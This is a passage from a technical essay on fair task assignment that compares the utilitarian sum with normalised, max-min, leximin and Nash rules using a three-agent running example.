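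There are two exceptions in practice. The first is when an agent can be idle. Suppose there is no task 3, so the best assignment is A1 B2, with a total of 19 and C idle. If we add 5 to C's values for the two tasks but leave the value of idleness at zero, A1 C2 becomes the best, with a total of 20 and B idle. The constant must also be added to C's value for the dummy task, since being idle is one of C's options. The second exception is the price of fairness, which is a ratio. If we add 10 to every number in the running example, A1 B2 C3 is still the best, but its total is now 50 and that of A3 B1 C2 is 45. The measured loss from choosing A3 B1 C2 falls from 25 percent to 10 percent, so a study can report a meaningless percentage even if its baseline assignment is right.

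Multiplying a row, by contrast, can change the best assignment. If we multiply C's row by k, A1 B2 C3 totals 19 + k and A1 B3 C2 totals 14 + 5k. The second total is larger when k exceeds 1.25, and no other assignment overtakes it. Swapping tasks between B and C takes five points from B and gives C four, so it raises the total if each of C's points is worth more than 1.25 of B's. Multiplying B's row by less than 0.8 has the same effect. Multiplying the whole table by one positive number doesn't change the best assignment, so with n agents the utilitarian rule requires n − 1 correct ratios between their units. If the numbers are benefits to recipients, the same problem applies to the columns. For example, multiplying the third column by 1.5 also makes A1 B3 C2 the best assignment.

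The standard way to turn a person's preferences into numbers doesn't provide these ratios. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from a person's choices between gambles. A's row (10, 6, 5) implies that A is indifferent between getting task 2 for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of task 1 and an 80% chance of task 3, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. The rows (100, 60, 50) and (1, 0.2, 0) imply the same indifference. As Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014) explain in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, such numbers represent the same preferences after adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number. Adding a constant to one agent's row doesn't change which assignment has the highest total utility, but multiplying the row can.

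Some other rules are less sensitive to how each agent's utilities are scaled. Aldridge (2026) proves in *Multi-Dimensional Matching* that if the objective is the product of the agents' gains over a random assignment, rescaling one agent's utilities does not change the best allocation.

### Normalising the rows

Researchers often deal with the missing ratios by normalising, that is, by rescaling every row to a common standard. They may make each row add up to 1 (unit-sum), make its highest number 1, or stretch it so that its lowest number is 0 and its highest is 1 (unit-range). These three methods disagree about the running example:

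| Normalisation | Total of A1 B2 C3 | Total of A1 B3 C2 | Loss from choosing A3 B1 C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19 | 25% |
| Each row adds up to 1 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 14% |
| Each row's highest number is 1 | 2.20 | 2.44 | 16% |
| Each row runs from 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 40% |

C's numbers are small, so normalising makes C's points worth more relative to B's. The multiple is 18/8 = 2.25 when each row adds up to 1, and 9/5 = 1.8 when each row's highest number is 1. Rescaling each row to run from 0 to 1 makes it 5/4, which produces an exact tie. B and C both like task 2 best and task 3 least, so when they swap those tasks, one loses its full range and the other gains its full range, and rescaling makes the two ranges equal. The choice of normalisation also affects the price of fairness for A3 B1 C2, which ranges from 14 to 40 percent.

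Dividing by the sum or the maximum makes the zero point matter again. Adding a constant to an agent's row never changes the best assignment by itself, but if we add 3 to each number in C's row before dividing, both methods select A1 B2 C3 instead of A1 B3 C2. Unit-range normalisation is unaffected by such shifts, but it depends heavily on the worst task in the list. Suppose we add a fourth agent D and a fourth task that only D values, while A, B and C rate it 5, 0 and 1. D takes task 4 in the best assignment, but B's rating of 0 widens B's range from 5 points to 9. In the trade with C, B now loses only 5/9 of its range, while C gains all of its own. B's rating of a task it doesn't receive therefore breaks the tie in C's favour.

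*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, by Aziz, collects seven quite different kinds of reason for normalising utilities. One is equal say, because giving every voter a single unit of utility to spread over the options is like giving each of them one vote. This is a good reason in a committee, but the unit then measures influence, and it does not imply that B and C would benefit equally from their favourite tasks. Another reason is technical. Without normalisation, there is little hope of proving that a rule always achieves a reasonable share of the highest total. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also need normalisation for their guarantees. They concede that summing normalised values is "arguably a less natural objective", although they defend doing so.

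We may also care about the share of its own best outcome that each agent achieves, which supports dividing by the row maximum. *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) develops a related idea. It defines each person's ability as the most they could achieve if they could dictate the outcome, and characterises rules that measure welfare relative to that ability. In the running example the abilities are 10, 9 and 5. Dividing by them corrects an error if C's numbers are low only because C uses the scale cautiously. But if C gains less from every task, dividing counts C's small gains as large ones, which may be fair to C but no longer maximises the total benefit.

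The most robust justification in Aziz's list concerns Pareto efficiency. Under unit-sum normalisation, the total for A1 B2 C3 is 83 percent of the maximum, so no other assignment can raise every agent's value by more than about 20 percent, because its total would exceed the maximum. Multiplying an agent's row by a positive constant doesn't change that agent's percentage gain, so this guarantee doesn't require comparing values between agents. But it doesn't determine who should get task 2, because A1 B2 C3 and A1 B3 C2 are both Pareto efficient.

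### Rankings and grades

If agents supply only rankings, any decreasing list of numbers represents each ranking equally well, so the sum depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Harsanyi argues that rankings alone cannot support a sum. If we could compare B's gains with C's, we could measure each of B's gains against the same gain of C's, and so compare B's gains with one another. That requires more information about B than a ranking contains.

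Grades such as "good" and "poor" raise the same problem even when they mean the same thing to everyone. Drissi Oudghiri, Perny and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Sugeno Integral in Optimal Assignment Problems with Qualitative Utilities*, give an example with four agents, four tasks and five grades: ++, +, 0, − and −−. One assignment gives the agents 0, +, 0 and +, and another gives them ++, +, + and −. If the five grades are encoded as 3, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the first assignment is optimal, by 6 to 5. If they are encoded as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the second is optimal, by 3 to 2. Both encodings preserve the order of the grades, but they differ in how far − falls below 0, which the order does not determine. Comparing the worst-off agents requires only the order, and the first assignment does better on that comparison under either encoding because its lowest grade is 0 and the second's is −.

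A popular way to avoid the problem is to add up ranks. With three tasks, a first choice might score 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. Drissi Oudghiri and colleagues note that this is the Hungarian method run on ranks, so it needs no new algorithm. In the running example, the assignments A1 B2 C3 and A1 B3 C2 both score 4, because B and C rank the tasks the same way.

Adding ranks assumes that each step down the list loses the same amount of value, for every agent and at every position. A loses 4 points by moving from first to second choice and 1 point by moving from second to third, but each move changes the rank by one. Ekici and colleagues, whose own fairness criterion compares ranks across agents, call this comparability "a substantive assumption". They also show that the same ranks can be interpreted in opposite ways. If one agent ranks a task second and another ranks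 it fourth, their criterion gives the second agent the stronger claim, because an agent who can't get even a fourth choice will end up with something worse. An earlier criterion, rank envy-freeness, favours the first agent because it treats the higher ranking as a sign of greater eagerness.

### Doubts about comparing different people's benefits

The classic attack on the idea of a common unit comes from the economist Lionel Robbins. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he criticised the argument that moving income from rich to poor must increase total satisfaction. He observed that we can settle which of two things a person prefers by asking or by watching what the person does. But if one person has £1,000 a year and another has £2,000, and each claims to get more satisfaction from a little extra money, no observation could settle who is right. "There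 is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people," he wrote. He admitted that people make such comparisons every day, but he considered them conventions that could be defended as convenient or moral, not as scientific.

Robbins imagined a man who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Robbins thought we could call this hateful but couldn't prove it false. In the preference matrix, the man's claim amounts to multiplying some rows by ten. Doing this to C's row in the running example would make A1 B3 C2 the best assignment, with 64 points against 29.

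*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes the formal version of this problem. A change to the numbers that adds no information should not change how a rule ranks the outcomes. Kenneth Arrow proved that no satisfactory rule exists when the only information is each person's own ranking, and Sen proved that also knowing the sizes of each person's gains doesn't help if comparisons between people are still impossible. These theorems are about social choice in general, where people may have any preferences over the outcomes. In an assignment problem, agents care only about their own tasks, so the theorems don't automatically apply, but the dependence on C's scale is an instance of the same difficulty.

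Harsanyi thought that Robbins and others had exaggerated the difficulty. When we decide which friend should get a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, for example, we compare their gains by asking who would enjoy it most. He supposed that a person's utility depends on the person's situation and on psychological characteristics such as upbringing and experience, through laws that are the same for everyone. We know these laws badly and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but that doesn't make our judgements meaningless. He did accept that some comparisons may be impossible, such as judging how much other people enjoy abstract art that we don't enjoy ourselves. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparison, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest gain a person can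 notice, which could in principle serve as the common unit.

Harsanyi also gave a positive argument for summing in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). He considered an impartial person who is equally likely to end up in anyone's place. If the places are those of A, B and C, that person can expect 20/3 (about 6.67) from A1 B2 C3 and 19/3 (about 6.33) from A1 B3 C2. Maximising this average also maximises the total. But to value the gamble, the person must already be able to compare being A with task 1 and being C with task 2. The argument explains why someone with comparable numbers should add them, but not where to get those numbers.

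His aggregation theorem has the same gap. Its premises, set out in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, are that individual and moral evaluations both follow expected utility theory, and that a prospect at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall. It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that the weights can be unequal. Doubling C's row and halving C's weight gives the same sum, so choosing the weights is the same problem as scaling the rows. Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, about premise 1. Utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being at all, and equating the two takes a separate argument. *Fair Utilitarianism* lists several later writers who have defended equating them.

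Sen rejects Robbins's conclusion without requiring exact comparisons. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't put everyone's utilities on one precise scale. Such partial comparability is often enough for a decision. In the running example, A1 B2 C3 remains the best assignment as long as C's points are worth less than 1.25 times B's and less than 5 times A's. A researcher who is sure only that no agent's points are worth more than 1.2 times another's can still be sure of the choice. If one agent's points might be worth twice another's, the table doesn't determine whether B or C should get task 2. Recomputing the best assignment for a range of plausible multiples shows whether the choice depends on them, and a fast solver can do this quickly.

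### Measuring a common quantity

A designer can avoid much of this trouble by measuring something that already has a common unit. Suppose the numbers in the running example are minutes saved. The trade between B and C then loses five minutes and gains four, which anyone can check with a clock. Robbins's objection doesn't apply, because nobody is comparing satisfactions. Probabilities work the same way. If p_ij is the chance that robot i completes task j, the total is the expected number of completed tasks. Normalising such numbers does harm. If each row were scaled to sum to one, the designer would choose A1 B3 C2 and save 19 minutes instead of 20, because the scaling counts a minute of C's as more than two minutes of B's.

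This reply is sound for premise 2 if the designer's goal is to save time, but premise 1 remains a difficulty. A minute can decide whether someone having a heart attack survives, while someone on the way to the cinema may hardly notice it. If the total is supposed to represent welfare, the designer must estimate what a minute is worth to each person, which again requires comparing people.

Sen's approach lies between comparing minutes and comparing mental states. He notes that we could also compare resources or opportunities, but that people differ in what they can do with the same resources, for example because of illness or where they live. On this view, a dispatcher could give more weight to a minute saved for a patient in danger, based on medical facts that others can check, without claiming to measure anyone's happiness.

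## What the highest total rewards and what it ignores

If a designer's numbers measure real benefits on a common scale, premises 1 and 2 hold. The argument for the highest total then depends on the two moral premises, that nothing matters except these benefits and that a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. The utilitarian rule has one merit that doesn't depend on either moral premise.

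### Efficiency

Every assignment with the highest total is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other assignment makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Such an assignment would increase at least one number in the sum and decrease none, so its total would be higher than the highest total, which is impossible.

A Pareto-efficient assignment need not have the highest total, as Aziz, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Computing Welfare-Maximizing Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*. Four of the six assignments in the running example are Pareto efficient, with totals of 20, 19, 16 and 15. The other two, which both total 12, are not. A2 B3 C1 gives the agents 6, 4 and 2, while A1 B3 C2 would give them 10, 4 and 5. Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement, and Aziz and colleagues cite evidence from course allocation, where Pareto-efficient procedures did poorly on the share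 of students who got their first choice and on the average rank.

The proof doesn't require comparing one agent's rewards with another's. If we multiply each row by its own positive number, a different assignment may have the highest total, but it will still be Pareto efficient. When no agent has ties in its row, we can reach every Pareto efficient assignment this way. In any Pareto efficient assignment, at least one agent holds its favourite task. Otherwise we could go from any agent to the holder of its favourite task, then to the holder of that agent's favourite, and so on until some agent came up twice. The agents in this loop could all move to their favourites without affecting anyone else.

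Setting aside the agent with its favourite task and repeating the argument for the rest puts the agents in an order. The assignment gets the highest total if each agent's multiplier is large enough compared with those of later agents. For A3 B1 C2, which gives every agent 5, the order is C, B, A. Multiplying the rows of A, B and C by 1, 6 and 9 gives this assignment a total of 80, compared with 79 for A1 B3 C2 and 73 for A1 B2 C3. Efficiency is therefore not a reason to weight the agents equally.

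### Comparative advantage

Suppose two agents have the rows (10, 9) and (8, 2). The first agent has the higher number for both tasks, but the rule gives it task 2 because that assignment totals 9 + 8 = 17, while the opposite one totals 10 + 2 = 12. The first agent loses only 1 point by taking task 2 instead of task 1, whereas the second would lose 6. Economists say the second agent has a comparative advantage in task 1.

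In trade theory, comparative advantage depends on ratios because workers can divide their time between products. Here each agent takes one whole task, so the assignment with the highest total depends on the differences between each agent's numbers. Suppose the first agent's row is (10, 7) and the second agent's is (2, 1). The second agent has the higher ratio of task 1 to task 2, but the first agent takes task 1 because its difference is 3 and the second agent's is 1.

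Hastings, Oren and Reingold, in *OWA for Bipartite Assignments*, warn that maximising the sum "inherently favors agents with higher valuations". But adding a constant to an agent's row doesn't change the best assignment, so high valuations alone give the agent no advantage. An agent benefits when it values the task it wants much more than the task it would otherwise get. The warning is correct when one agent's row is a scaled-up copy of another's, because scaling up also widens the differences between its valuations.

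An agent who is content with almost anything therefore tends to get what the others don't want. In the running example, B would lose 5 points by moving from task 2 to task 3, and C would lose 4, so C gets task 3. This is sensible staffing if the numbers measure skill, but if they measure liking, C does worse because it minds the move slightly less than B would.

With three or more agents, checking trades between pairs isn't enough to show that an assignment has the highest total. Suppose three agents' rewards for tasks 1, 2 and 3 are (5, 6, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (6, 0, 5), and the agents hold those tasks in that order, for a total of 15. If any two of them trade, the total falls to 11. If each agent moves to the next task and the third takes task 1, each gets 6 and the total rises to 18. An assignment is optimal only if no cycle of moves, of any length, improves the total. Mordant (2026) uses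 the cost version of this test in *A central limit theorem for the random assignment problem*. A robot team that improves its plan only by trades between two robots can get stuck below the highest total.

### Needs, priorities and deadlines

Under Premise 3, only the benefits in the table count. The utilitarian rule treats values of 10, 9 and 1 as equal to 7, 7 and 6, or 20, 0 and 0, because each set adds up to 20. It ignores whether C needs a good task most, whether C had the worst task last week, whether task 3 is urgent, and when the team will finish.

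A utilitarian can reply that the rewards should include these considerations. This works for any consideration that depends only on which agent takes which task. For example, a courier's p_ij can fall with every minute after the customer's deadline. A designer who thinks C's needs are greater can multiply C's row by a constant, and any constant above 1.25 will give C task 2. The designer can adjust for past burdens in the same way.

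A fixed bonus has no effect, though, whether the designer adds it to C's row or to the column of an urgent task that some agent will do anyway. To get a better-suited agent for the urgent task, the designer must enlarge the differences within its column, for example by multiplying every entry by a number greater than 1. A fixed bonus on a task does matter when there are more tasks than agents, because it then affects which tasks remain undone.

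The reply fails for considerations that depend on the whole assignment. Suppose the numbers in the running example are minutes, and the three agents start work at the same time. The team finishes when its slowest agent does, so its finishing time is the largest of the three numbers. The assignment with the lowest total takes 12 minutes of work, and the team finishes after 6 minutes. With A3 B1 C2, the work takes 15 minutes in total, but the team finishes after 5.

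No table of numbers can give the six assignments totals equal to these finishing times. The assignments A1 B2 C3, A2 B3 C1 and A3 B1 C2 form one group, and the other three form a second. Each group contains all nine pairs exactly once, so the totals in each group must add up to the same amount, whatever numbers are in the table. In the running example, both groups add up to 47. But the finishing times add up to 10 + 6 + 5 = 21 in the first group and 10 + 9 + 6 = 25 in the second.

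Finding the assignment that finishes earliest is a different problem, called the bottleneck assignment problem. Spivey's *Asymptotic Moments of the Bottleneck Assignment Problem* illustrates it with machines that work in parallel. The Hungarian method can still solve it if we transform the numbers (here, raising them all to the sixth power is enough), but the total it minimises is then no longer a number of minutes.

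### How much one agent can lose

If a unit of reward counts the same whoever receives it, a large enough gain to one agent can outweigh any loss to another. Suppose two agents' rewards for two tasks are the rows (M, 1) and (1, 0). Giving the first agent task 1 produces a total of M, while the opposite assignment gives each agent 1, for a total of 2. Whenever M is above 2, maximising the total leaves the second agent with 0, although both could have had 1. This loss can be made arbitrarily large by scaling up the whole table. Hastings and colleagues conclude that maximising the sum cannot even approximate the best result for the worst-off agent.

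The same thing can happen with costs over a series of steps. *The Multi-Stage Assignment Problem* (J, Dhamal and Jain, 2025) studies agents who each follow their own path through several stages, and gives an example with two agents and two routes. Suppose there are ten steps, each step along one route costs 9, each step along the other costs nothing, and a step that crosses between routes costs 10. The lowest total is 90, all of it borne by one agent. If the agents exchange routes at the fifth step, the total rises by 12 percent to 101, but it is split between them as 46 and 55.

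A utilitarian can reply that such examples use the wrong numbers. If p_ij is an amount of money or time, an agent who already has a lot usually benefits less from a little more, and the table should contain the benefit instead of the amount. Because each agent takes just one task, we can replace every p_ij with its square root and run the Hungarian method again. In the two-agent example, the second agent then gets 0 only if M is above 4, rather than above 2.

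A curve makes such outcomes less common but doesn't rule them out. With square roots, a large enough M still leaves the second agent with nothing. With p/(1 + p), two payoffs of 1 add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while M alone always counts for less than 1, so both agents get 1 for every M in this table. But if we replace each 1 in the table with 0.1, a large M again leaves the second agent with nothing.

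This reply works when the planner has evidence about how benefits diminish. It doesn't answer prioritarians, who think a gain matters more when it goes to a worse-off person, even if the numbers already account for diminishing returns. A prioritarian and a utilitarian might apply the same curve and choose the same assignment, but the utilitarian treats the curve as a claim about how much people benefit, which evidence could refute, while the prioritarian treats it as a moral weight and so rejects premise 4.

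A utilitarian can also reply that a higher total makes compensation possible. In the two-agent example, the first agent could give the second 1 and keep M − 1, which is more than the 1 it would otherwise get. This is a good reply if the agents share some currency, such as money, and the first agent actually pays.

A third reply is that maximizing the total can benefit every agent in the long run. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, one allocation gives two agents rewards of 3 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 5. If the agents' positions are assigned at random each day, each agent averages 3 a day under the second allocation but only 2 under the first. But an agent who is always in the same position, such as the slowest robot in a fleet, doesn't benefit from this averaging.

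Premise 4 is most plausible when every unit is the same kind of thing and obviously matters equally. Aziz and colleagues suggest vaccines as a case where the sum is a natural measure. If each number is a person's chance of surviving with a given vaccine, the total is the expected number of survivors. Even here, some people would accept slightly fewer expected survivors to avoid leaving one person with almost no chance.

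### The typical case

Worst cases may be rare, so mathematicians study the typical case by filling a large table with independent random costs and finding the lowest total. In the standard version, the costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which makes small costs more common than large ones. An agent's lowest cost among n tasks then averages 1/n, so if all n agents could have their lowest-cost task, the expected total would be 1, whatever the value of n.

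Competition for the same tasks raises the total. The expected total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². *Moment generating functions in combinatorial optimization* (2026) notes that this is 49/36, or about 1.36, for three agents. *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem* (Aldous, 2000) proved that the expected total tends to π²/6, about 1.645, as n grows. The limit is the same for costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Mordant proved that the total for these costs is approximately normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 1.33/√n, or 0.04 for a thousand agents.

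Aldous also proved that the chance of an agent getting its k-th lowest-cost task tends to 1/2ᵏ. About half the agents get their lowest-cost task, a quarter get their second lowest and an eighth their third. Only about one in a thousand gets a task outside its ten lowest-cost ones. The density he derived for one agent's cost implies that the chance that this cost exceeds x/n tends to x/(eˣ − 1). The area under this curve is π²/6, which is the average cost in units of 1/n.

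Ahlberg, Deijfen and Sfragara (2024), in *Mean field stable matchings*, analysed the greedy procedure on the same kind of table. Their formulas allow a comparison for a thousand agents, using the limits for large n in the last two rows:

| | Lowest total | Greedy procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 1.64 | 7.49 |
| Agents who get their cheapest task | 50% | 60% |
| Agents who pay more than 10/n | 0.05% | 9% |

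The greedy procedure gives more agents their first choice, but it takes nearly all the very low-cost pairs early and leaves high-cost ones for the end. The lowest-total assignment uses only about half of the very low-cost pairs, which helps it avoid the high-cost ones. On random tables, minimising the sum therefore gives badly placed agents some protection, because a very large cost adds a lot to the total.

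The worst-off agent still bears a cost several times the average. For n agents with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, Frieze and Sorkin (2001), in *The probabilistic relationship between the assignment and asymmetric traveling salesman problems*, proved that the largest cost in the lowest-total assignment is almost certainly between about ln n/n and a constant times ln n/n. The bottleneck optimum, which is the smallest possible value of the largest cost, has the same order of magnitude. Spivey calculates its expected value as about (ln n + 1.27)/n, which for a thousand agents is 0.0082, or five times the average cost under the utilitarian rule.

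Frieze and Sorkin leave their constant unspecified, so their theorem doesn't determine how much higher the worst-off agent's cost is under the utilitarian rule. As a rough estimate, the formula x/(eˣ − 1) implies that about one agent in a thousand has a cost above 0.0091, which is only slightly more than 0.0082. But the formula describes a typical agent and may be inaccurate for the worst-off one.

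The results for costs also apply to preferences spread evenly between 0 and 1, since subtracting each preference from 1 gives costs that are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest total is then about n − 1.645, so the average agent gets nearly the maximum of 1. According to *On the maximum of random assignment process* (2022), the highest total grows like n√(2 ln n) for preferences from a standard normal distribution and like n ln n for exponential ones.

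All these results assume that the agents' numbers are unrelated. If all the agents instead have the same row, every assignment has the same total, and exactly one agent gets its first choice while another gets its last. Many real tables are somewhere between these two cases, because most agents like short, easy tasks and dislike long or dangerous ones. The random results therefore likely understate how badly some agents fare under the utilitarian rule in practice.

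### Near-ties and small errors

A small change in the table can determine which agent does badly. If C's number for task 2 in the running example is 5.9 instead of 5, the rule still selects A1 B2 C3, with a total of 20. If the number is 6.1, the rule selects A1 B3 C2, with a total of 20.1. B falls from 9 to 4 and C rises from 1 to 6.1, although the highest total changes by only 0.1. The two assignments tie when the number is exactly 6, as described earlier.

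The highest total is much less sensitive to errors in the table than the agents' individual results are. If every number is off by at most e, for example because of rounding, the assignment of n agents that appears best falls short of the true maximum by at most 2ne. But an error that barely changes the total can still make one agent lose most of its value.

*Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) credits Mills-Tettey, Stentz and Dias with studying how changes in the costs affect the Hungarian algorithm's answer. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem* (2020) considers how much all the numbers can change at once without changing the best assignment. In the running example, if only one number changes, the best assignment stays the same as long as A's 10 for task 1 falls by less than 4 points or B's 9 for task 2 falls by less than 1. If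 all nine numbers may be wrong at once, the choice is safe only when each error is below a quarter of a point, because the one-point gap between A1 B2 C3 and A1 B3 C2 depends on four numbers whose errors can add up.

Near-ties are common in large random tables. For costs between 0 and 1, Frieze and Sorkin proved that the expected gap between the best and second-best assignments is at least about 1/n² and at most a constant times ln n/n². For a thousand agents, the lower bound is about one millionth, while the expected total for the best assignment is about 1.64. But the second-best assignment may differ from the best for only a few agents. Aldous proved that changing the tasks of any fixed share of the agents raises the expected total by at least a fixed amount, however large n is. *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations* (Chatterjee and Ray,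 2024) proves a related kind of stability for several problems, including random assignment. Redrawing different small parts of the data produces optimal solutions that are mostly close to one of a limited number of solutions.

Giving many agents different tasks may add little to the total being minimized. In *Scaling and Universality in Continuous Length Combinatorial Optimization*, Aldous and Percus simulated a closely related problem in which n points pair up with one another. They found that the increase in the total grows roughly as the cube of the share of pairs changed. Changing 11 percent of the pairs added 0.004 to a minimum of 1.645, and changing 24 percent added 0.035, or about 2 percent. If large assignment problems behave the same way, a planner who accepts a total 2 percent above the minimum can give about a quarter of the agents different tasks. However, these are the changes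 that increase the total least, and they may not help the agents who are worst off.

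## Rules that give weight to the worst-off

A planner who wants better results for the worst-off agents can change the objective and leave the rest of the problem as it is. The max-min rule looks only at the lowest value any agent gets. Leximin goes on to compare the second-lowest value, then the third, and so on. The Nash rule multiplies the agents' values, and an ordered weighted average adds them with larger weights for worse-off agents. In the running example, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the ordered weighted average, the scores are:

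| Assignment | Values of A, B, C | Total | Lowest value | Product | Weighted 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 B2 C3 | 10, 9, 1 | 20 | 1 | 90 | 31 |
| A1 B3 C2 | 10, 4, 5 | 19 | 4 | 200 | 32 |
| A3 B2 C1 | 5, 9, 2 | 16 | 2 | 90 | 25 |
| A3 B1 C2 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 | 30 |
| A2 B3 C1 | 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 2 | 48 | 20 |
| A2 B1 C3 | 6, 5, 1 | 12 | 1 | 30 | 19 |

Max-min and leximin choose A3 B1 C2, which gives everyone 5. The Nash rule and the ordered weighted average choose A1 B3 C2, so they accept the trade between B and C that the utilitarian rule rejects.

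### The max-min rule

The max-min rule chooses an assignment whose lowest value is as high as possible. This is the bottleneck assignment problem, described earlier for finishing times, with preferences instead of costs. Lujak and colleagues describe the usual method, the threshold algorithm, which removes every agent-task pair valued below a chosen threshold and checks whether the remaining pairs still contain a complete assignment. The check needs only the search tree of the Hungarian method, not the potentials, because each pair is either allowed or not.

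In the running example, a threshold of 5 leaves the pairs A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and C2. C must take task 2, so B takes task 1 and A takes task 3. A threshold of 6 leaves C with no pair, so 5 is the most the worst-off agent can get. Only numbers in the table need testing. If one threshold fails, all higher ones fail too, so each check can halve the remaining candidates. A table for a thousand agents has at most a million different numbers, so about 20 checks are enough.

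One objection to max-min as a rule of fairness is that it allows any loss to better-off agents for any gain to the worst-off. Moving from A1 B3 C2 to A3 B1 C2 raises the lowest value from 4 to 5, but A loses 5 points. The rule would still require the move if A lost 5,000 points, or if hundreds of agents like A each lost 5. Its defenders can reply that no agent ends up worse off than the worst-off agent would otherwise have been. A falls to 5, but B would have had 4 without the move. This is a strong reply if an agent needs 5 to get by. If 4 is already comfortable, it is hard to see why one more point for B should matter more than everything A loses.

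### Leximin

The max-min rule can also rank assignments equally when it shouldn't. Suppose C valued every task at 1. Every assignment would then have a lowest value of 1, so the rule would rank all six equally. But A2 B1 C3 would give values of 6, 5 and 1, while A1 B2 C3 would give 10, 9 and 1, which is better for A and B and no worse for C.

Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest, and so on. Here it chooses A1 B2 C3. A leximin assignment is always Pareto efficient, because a change that helps someone and hurts nobody raises the first value that differs in the sorted list.

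Leximin can be rewritten as a linear sum assignment problem. We give each different number in the table a penalty, starting with 1 for the highest number and multiplying by n + 1 at each step down. In the running example, the numbers 10, 9, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1 get the penalties 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096. The total penalty is 192 for A3 B1 C2, 321 for A1 B3 C2 and 4,101 for A1 B2 C3. One agent with a given number adds more to the total than all three agents would if each had the next higher number. The leximin assignment therefore has the lowest total penalty, and the Hungarian method finds it.

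The penalties grow too fast for large tables. With a thousand agents and a million different preferences, the largest penalty would have about three million digits. Khoo, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *A Greedy and Distributable Approach to the Lexicographic Bottleneck Assignment Problem*, cite a standard method that avoids such numbers by working in up to n rounds. Each round first finds the lowest value that some agent must accept. It then finds how few agents must accept that value by running a linear sum assignment in which each pair at that value counts as 1 and each better pair as 0. An assignment achieves this minimum exactly when all its pairs are tight at the end of the run, so the next round can keep to the tight pairs and consider the next value up. The running time grows as n⁴.

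Khoo and colleagues' own algorithm takes n³ time, and robots can run it by exchanging messages. It finds a max-min assignment, fixes the pairs that every max-min assignment contains, and repeats this with the remaining agents and tasks. In the running example, ruling out C2 lowers the highest achievable minimum value from 5 to 2, and ruling out either A3 or B1 lowers it to 4, so the algorithm fixes all three pairs at once.

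Ties between costs can make this algorithm return an assignment that is not leximin. In the paper's example, one agent has a cost of 2 for either task, and the other has a cost of 1 for the first task and 2 for the second. One possible assignment has costs of 2 and 1, and the other has costs of 2 and 2, so the largest cost is 2 in both. The two assignments have no agent-task pair in common, so the algorithm chooses arbitrarily and may return the worse one. It reports when it has made such a choice. If all the costs differ, as measured distances usually do, the algorithm is certain to return the leximin assignment.

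Leximin still gives the worst-off agent absolute priority, so the objection about A's loss applies to it as well.

### The Nash rule

The Nash rule chooses an assignment with the highest product of the agents' values. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the Hungarian method finds an exact solution when we replace every p_ij with log p_ij. Rasheed, Ghalme and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Stable Matching*, give the running time as n³, the same as for the utilitarian rule. With natural logarithms, A1 B3 C2 scores 2.30 + 1.39 + 1.61 = 5.30, the logarithm of 200, and A1 B2 C3 scores 2.30 + 2.20 + 0 = 4.50, the logarithm of 90.

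The potentials become factors, which are multiplied instead of added. Suppose the factors are 5, 4 and 2 for agents A, B and C, and 2, 2.5 and 1 for tasks 1, 2 and 3. For every pair, the agent's factor times the task's factor is at least the preference. For B and task 2, for example, 4 × 2.5 = 10, and the preference is 9. Multiplying these inequalities over any assignment shows that its product of preferences cannot exceed the product of all six factors, which is 200. The assignment A1 B3 C2 reaches this limit, so no assignment has a higher product.

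The Nash rule depends on proportional changes in value. When B and C trade tasks, C's value rises fivefold while B's falls to four ninths of what it was, so the product more than doubles. Changing from there to A3 B1 C2 would lower the product, because it would halve A's value and raise B's by only a quarter, so the rule selects A1 B3 C2.

Lim, Neoh and Teh (2026), in *The Cost of EFX*, place the total, the product and the lowest value in one family, the p-means. The p-mean of n values is the average of their p-th powers, raised to the power 1/p. With p = 1, it is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks assignments as the product does. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest value. In the running example, A1 B2 C3 is best for p above about 0.74, and A3 B1 C2 is best for p below about −2.8. All values of p in between select A1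 B3 C2, so this choice doesn't depend on the exact p within that range.

The Hungarian method can maximise any of these p-means for a fixed, finite p. It works whenever the objective is a sum of terms that each depend only on one agent's own value. We compute the term for each pair, put it in the table in place of p_ij, and run the method as usual. The square roots used earlier, the logarithms and the leximin penalties are all terms of this kind.

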